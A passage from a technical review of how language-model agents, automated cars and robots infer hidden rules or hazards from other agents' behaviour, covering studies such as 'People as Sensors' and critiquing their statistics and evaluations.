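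The researchers tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the strongest succeeded in 55.3% of attempts. The models sometimes corrected their behavior after receiving a red X themselves, but they learned little from watching others obey or break the rule, even though a peer that walks around a zone when the direct route crosses it provides the same kind of evidence as the furniture robot's swerve. The design of the test may be part of the reason. A model could see only the last ten steps and a permanent record of violations, so it lost any evidence from compliant behavior that it had not written down. But this doesn't explain why the models learned so little from other agents' violations, which stayed in the record.

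Learning from one's own violations is a poor way to learn safety constraints. Someone who breaks a rule about queueing can apologize and do better next time, but a robot that discovers a drop by driving over it may not get another chance. Fine-tuning models to predict which actions were permissible, for themselves and for others, improved their overall results somewhat but hardly improved their ability to learn from others' behavior.

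### Copying habits along with rules

An agent that pays attention to its peers may learn too much from them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a group of language models that discuss difficult exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden rule, such as using more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response", so the newcomer can tell that something was wrong but not what.

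Newcomers that only kept a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even with a much stronger model. The researchers added a separate component that analyzed the group's messages and edited the newcomer's message to fit. The designs they tried, including one that compared accepted messages with rejected ones, helped considerably, but the results varied with the type of rule and the model.

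In another experiment, the group also had habits that nobody enforced. In one example, the only real rule was to include a particular symbol, but members also tended to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer concluded that all four were compulsory. In general, the better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more irrelevant habits it copied. These extra rules are false inferences, like the nonexistent obstacles that action matching added to a robot's map.

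Copying everything can be sensible when it has no downside and a refusal has a large one, but the newcomers continued to do it even when the researchers penalized unnecessary copying. Designs that took refusals into account copied somewhat less, but still copied unnecessarily.

If the group's members always used all four features, the newcomer could not have learned which ones mattered by watching them. The newcomer could have found out by leaving out one feature at a time, which would have taken at most four messages and risked only a refusal. A robot cannot safely test in the same way whether its partner avoids a patch of floor out of habit or because of a hidden hole.

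## What human drivers reveal about hidden hazards

To infer a hidden hazard from the behavior of a human driver ahead, an automated car has to learn from recordings how people drive when a hazard is present and when it isn't. It can't work backward from a known decision rule, because drivers differ in how early and how hard they brake, and the car has no direct way to tell what this driver would have done on a clear road. Researchers call this approach "people as sensors" because the observer treats another driver's behavior as a noisy reading of a part of the road that only that driver can see.

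### From driving behavior to a map

*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with an example of two cars nearing a crosswalk in neighboring lanes. The car in front blocks the other's view of a pedestrian, so the front driver's behavior is the only evidence of the pedestrian available to the car behind.

The observer divides the area ahead into an occupancy grid, a map in which each cell has a probability of being occupied. It interprets the driver's behavior from 21 numbers: the distance to the crosswalk, plus ten speeds and ten accelerations from the last half second. A clustering algorithm sorts many such records into ten groups of similar behavior. One group might contain steady approaches and another hard stops. The researchers then count how often each group occurs when a given cell is occupied and when it is free, and use Bayes' rule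 to update the cell's probability.

The method updates each cell separately, so a driver braking for one pedestrian raises the occupancy probability of many cells at once, and the map cannot record that only one of them is likely to be occupied.

Five people each tested the method in a driving simulator for about an hour. In half of the 1,440 interactions, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop and either crossed boldly, waited for the car to slow down or stood at the roadside. The researchers measured a map's error by how far its occupied and free cells were from the nearest matching cells in the true map, and vice versa. The average error was 1.085 for maps that ignored the driver's behavior and 0.169 for maps that used it.

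Drivers' reactions can't explain all of this improvement. At the start of each trial, before the driver had much to react to, the error was already down from 1.863 to 0.218. The clusters include the distance to the crosswalk, so the model could probably learn where pedestrians usually appeared in this simulator. Braking was also unusually informative in this setting, because the researchers had asked people to hold a steady 10 to 15 mph on a road with few other reasons to slow down. The same five people provided the data for both learning and testing.

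### A test on street video

The researchers also used 346 short video clips of real streets. The clips had labels for the driver's action but no speeds, so the model estimated the pedestrian's position from the label alone. The table shows the probability it assigned to the pedestrian's true position. A model with no information about the driver would have assigned 0.064 in every case.

| Driver's action | Probability at the true position |
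|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Decelerating | 0.080 |
| Accelerating | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car made the true position four times as probable, while a decelerating car raised that probability only slightly. This is unfortunate for an observer, because deceleration gives an earlier warning.

The estimate was much worse when the car was moving fast. Drivers usually go fast when the road is clear, but a driver who hasn't noticed a pedestrian may also go fast. An observer who relies on such a driver will be most confident that the road is clear when neither of them has seen the pedestrian. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the poor results to missing context and to the small number of fast and slow examples in the data.

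The test has two other limitations. The camera was in the reacting driver's own car, so the pedestrian was on film and the observer with the blocked view was imaginary. The researchers also measured the probability at a real pedestrian's position, so the results don't show how often a stopped car would make the observer infer a pedestrian who wasn't there.

### One behavior, several possible scenes

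A driver who keeps a constant speed may be on an empty road or in flowing traffic. A model that averages these two scenes produces a map in which every cell ahead is half occupied, which matches neither scene. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by letting the model produce several possible maps.

Their neural network has 100 discrete latent classes, which are categories it learns during training. Each class corresponds to one map of the area ahead of a driver, a grid of 20 by 30 cells that are each 1 m across. The network takes one second of a driver's movement as input and assigns a probability to each class. During training, a second part of the network also receives the true map and selects the classes that fit it, and the first part learns to make similar selections from the movement alone. For one driver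 at constant speed, the trained network gave almost equal probability to a map with an open lane and a map with traffic ahead. For a driver who was slowing down, the two most probable maps both showed something blocking the way.

The observer then combines the maps from all the drivers it can see. For each driver's map, it divides a weight of 1 for each hidden cell among "occupied", "free" and "undecided", always leaving 0.05 undecided. If a map makes a cell 80% likely to be occupied, the weights are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. To combine two drivers, the observer multiplies their weights, discards the combinations that pair "occupied" with "free", and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Two drivers at 80% give about 92%, and four give about 99%.

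Itkina and colleagues tested this on recordings of a busy real intersection without traffic lights, treating each of 578 cars in turn as the observer. They compared it with a version of the earlier clustering method that also combined information from several drivers. The table shows how often each method classified hidden cells correctly.

| Method | Occupied cells | Free cells | All hidden cells |
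|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of behavior | 83.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Latent classes, weights combined | 66.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Latent classes, simple average | 69.3% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The latent classes did better overall but missed a third of the occupied cells, twice as many as the clusters did. Missing an occupied cell is the more dangerous error for a car about to turn. Judging from the figures, only about 1 to 2% of the hidden cells were occupied, so these errors barely affect overall accuracy. A useless map that marked every hidden cell as free would still be right about 98% of the time.

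Itkina and colleagues also compared the overall structure of the maps, using a distance measure like the one in the simulator study. On this measure, the latent classes had a slightly lower error than the clusters (1.353 against 1.400). The method ran 56 times a second, which is fast enough for a moving car.

The method was tested on new cars at the same intersection used in training. Since the network takes each driver's position as input, it can learn where traffic usually stands there. Itkina and colleagues suspect this is why it predicted traffic ahead of one driver more strongly than ahead of another moving at a similar steady speed. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work at a new intersection.

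### Copied braking

In the earlier example of the parked van, one driver's braking raised the probability of a hidden pedestrian from 10% to 47%. Suppose that a second car now brakes too. If its driver also has a clear view and reacts only to what is in the road, this is new evidence. The first driver braked in 80 situations with a pedestrian and 90 without. The second would brake in 64 of the 80 and 9 of the 90:

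P(pedestrian | both brake) = 64 / 73 ≈ 88%

But the second driver may be braking only to avoid hitting the first car. In that case, the second driver would brake in all 170 situations, and a pedestrian would be present in 80 of them, so the probability is still 47%. An observer who counts the second car as independent evidence would wrongly raise it to 88%, and treating a third car the same way would raise it to 98%.

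Many real cases lie in between. If the second driver copies the first half the time and otherwise reacts to the road, the probability rises to about 59%. An observer could account for this by estimating how likely the second driver was to brake given that the first had braked. It would need to know who was following whom and who could see the crosswalk. A car in another lane with a clear view is much more informative than the next car in the queue, especially if it keeps going. If its driver reacts independently and doesn't brake, the probability falls from 47% to about 16%.

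The recordings of the intersection contain a likely example. Four drivers had stopped while a car that the observer couldn't see passed in front of them. One of the four was behind two of the others and would probably have had to stop anyway, but the method still combined all four as separate sources. It correctly inferred a hidden car, but its confidence would have been just as high if the driver at the front had stopped for no reason. As in an information cascade, the number of people doing the same thing is a poor guide to how many of them have seen anything.

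The simple average in the table is less vulnerable to this, since four drivers at 80% still average 80%. It was about as accurate as the more elaborate method, but it also doesn't rise when drivers really do confirm one another.

### Acting on the inference

In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019), a simulated car infers from a neighboring driver's actions whether there is a hidden pedestrian, and uses this to choose its speed. It assumes that people usually choose actions with a low cost, and it learns the cost function from recorded driving. It calculates the cost of the neighbor's action with and without a pedestrian, then plans the path with the lowest expected cost.

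In one simulation, a car in the next lane blocked an automated car's view of a crosswalk. When there was a pedestrian, the neighboring driver slowed down, and the automated car prepared to stop before it could see the pedestrian. An aggressive planner that ignored the neighboring car braked hard when the pedestrian came into view but still failed to yield. When there was no pedestrian, the neighboring driver kept going and so did the automated car, while a cautious planner slowed down unnecessarily.

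This planner drops a safety constraint altogether if the estimated probability of the corresponding hazard falls below a set threshold. An estimate as wrong as the one for fast-moving cars in the street videos could therefore lead the planner to drop the constraint when it is most needed.

Inferring that the way is clear is generally riskier than inferring a hazard. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) contains an example of each. In one scenario, a car at a junction sees another car roll to a stop, infers that a hidden vehicle is coming and gives way. In the other, a car infers that a stopped car is stuck behind a hidden vehicle and therefore turns through the gap. A wrong inference delays the car by a few seconds in the first case, but in the second the car may pull out in front of someone.

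A later model, presented in *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (2022), predicts both where hidden road users are and where they may go next, so a car in dense traffic need not always plan for the worst case. In *Social Occlusion Inference with Vectorized Representation for Autonomous Driving*, Huang and Sun (2023) use the layout of the road and the shape of the hidden areas, as well as the movements of visible cars, to infer what is hidden.

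### Robots among pedestrians

Pedestrians can serve as sensors too, although they move more freely than cars. In *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to cross a space in which six simulated people blocked its view of one another. A separate network compressed a full map showing everyone into a short list of numbers. The robot's network learned to produce the same numbers from one second of its own limited view, while also learning where to go. The researchers tested each version in 500 episodes.

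| What the robot sees | Trained to match the full map? | Reached goal without collision | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited view, present moment | No | 79% | 16.2 |
| Limited view, last second | No | 82% | 16.4 |
| Limited view, last second | Yes | 91% | 13.9 |
| Everything, last second | No | 87% | 17.6 |
| Everything, last second | Yes | 97% | 14.9 |

The robot trained to infer hidden people had half as many collisions as one with the same view but without this training. It also did better than a robot that could see everyone but lacked the training, so some of the gain must come from a better way of learning to navigate rather than from knowing where the hidden people were.

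The inferred maps support this reading. Overall, they were hardly closer to the true map than the robot's raw view was, with an error of 441 compared with 443. When Mun and colleagues trained the network to draw more accurate maps, the robot navigated worse. The network seems to have concentrated on people who might get in the robot's way, and a measure that counts every cell equally doesn't capture that.

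The simulated people all used the same avoidance rule in training and testing, and they ignored the robot. In a demonstration with a real robot, when three people suddenly turned right, the robot inferred that someone was hidden on the left and avoided a collision. Mun and colleagues don't report a success rate for the real robot.

Real pedestrians also turn for reasons unrelated to obstacles. Ranaraja (2024), in *Occlusion aware obstacle prediction using people as sensors*, infers obstacles from sudden turns and acknowledges that a person who changes plans can cause a false prediction. The method uses laser measurements to remove some false predictions and combines predictions from several people to reduce uncertainty. Combining them has the same weakness as counting every braking car, since friends who turn together to enter a shop would seem to confirm the same obstacle.

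### Looking for the cause of braking

Since 2024, researchers have also tried to use the context a human driver would consider. *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (Melo, Martín and colleagues, 2024) combines brake lights, deceleration and distance with features such as crosswalks and roadside vegetation. Its model predicts a little over a second ahead whether a pedestrian is hidden. It found 93% of the hidden pedestrians, and 89% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.91, compared with about 0.5 for two networks given only the images.

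The comparison favors the model with context, because it received labels for the crosswalks and brake lights, some of them made by hand, while the other networks had to find everything in the pictures. The test set was also small, with 17 clips, some real and some simulated. Most importantly, hidden pedestrians are common in this dataset, appearing in 28% of the frames that have no visible pedestrian. If the test clips had the same mix, the model raised a false alarm in about 4.5% of the frames without a pedestrian. On a road where someone is hidden only 1% of the time, only about one in six of the same model's alarms would be correct.

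Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, collected 523 driving scenarios in which a visible sign, such as sudden braking, came before a hazard. The median gap between the sign and the hazard's appearance was 1.63 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 23 m. That extra distance could easily determine whether the car stops in time.

The researchers trained models that process images and language to explain the sign, name the likely hazard and suggest an action. The largest model's score for suitable actions rose from 0.60 to 0.81 out of 1, but its score for identifying the hazard rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. It had apparently learned to slow down more reliably than to identify the reason. Its score for avoiding unsupported claims about risks improved from 0.04 to 0.26 but remained poor. The model also took 2.35 seconds to answer, and in most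 scenarios the hazard would have been visible by then. A smaller model took 1.49 seconds, which would use up almost all of the median warning time.

Liu and colleagues point out that a car may also brake for a traffic light or the car ahead. But a hazard follows in all their scenarios, so their test can't show how often a model would react to ordinary braking.

*Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, from some of the same researchers, that looks for these other explanations. One of its 177 logical rules is that if a vehicle brakes unexpectedly for no visible reason, there may be an unseen object. In one example, a car ahead brakes for a pedestrian the camera can't see. The system finds no visible cause and recommends braking hard, while a system that looks up generally relevant rules recommends only gentle braking. Checking for a visible cause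 could also protect against copied braking, if the observer can see that the second car is following the first.

On a test set of 387 scenes, the rules raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 86.2 to 90.3 out of 100. The gain reflects every kind of risk in the rules, from cars cutting in to right-of-way problems, so it doesn't show how much came from interpreting other drivers. The rules also depend on what the cameras detect. If the cameras miss a red light, an ordinary stop looks like a reaction to something hidden.

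### From recordings to safer driving

Recordings can show whether an inferred hazard was there, how early the sign appeared and, if they include enough ordinary traffic, how often drivers brake without a hazard. They can't show what would have happened if the observing car had acted differently. A car that brakes early for a possible pedestrian may avoid a collision, or the car behind may run into it. In the parked-van example, a car that braked whenever the driver ahead did would brake needlessly in 90 of 170 cases, each time giving the next driver a misleading sign.

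To measure the effect on safety, researchers need closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. Researchers tested the 2025 language models only in open loop, by scoring a planned path against a recorded scene. Training on braking and other signs raised the planning score from 67.1 to 71.1 out of 100, and the researchers left closed-loop driving to future work. Sun and colleagues ran a closed-loop test, but it covered only one situation, a simulated crosswalk. Mun and colleagues ran many more closed-loop trials, but with a robot among pedestrians instead of a car in traffic. None of these results comes from a car on a public road that acted on what it inferred from other drivers.

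Better tests are becoming available. *OnCue* (2026) generates simulated encounters in which researchers can choose when a hidden hazard comes into view without changing where and when it would meet the car. Its closed-loop experiments measure how planners cope with more or less time to react. They vary when the hazard becomes visible, but not how other drivers behave. Testing people as sensors this way would also require simulated drivers who sometimes brake late, brake for nothing or copy the car in front. In Sun and colleagues' crosswalk scenario, the other driver slowed down when there was a pedestrian and kept going when there wasn't, so that driver was a far better sensor than real drivers are likely to be.
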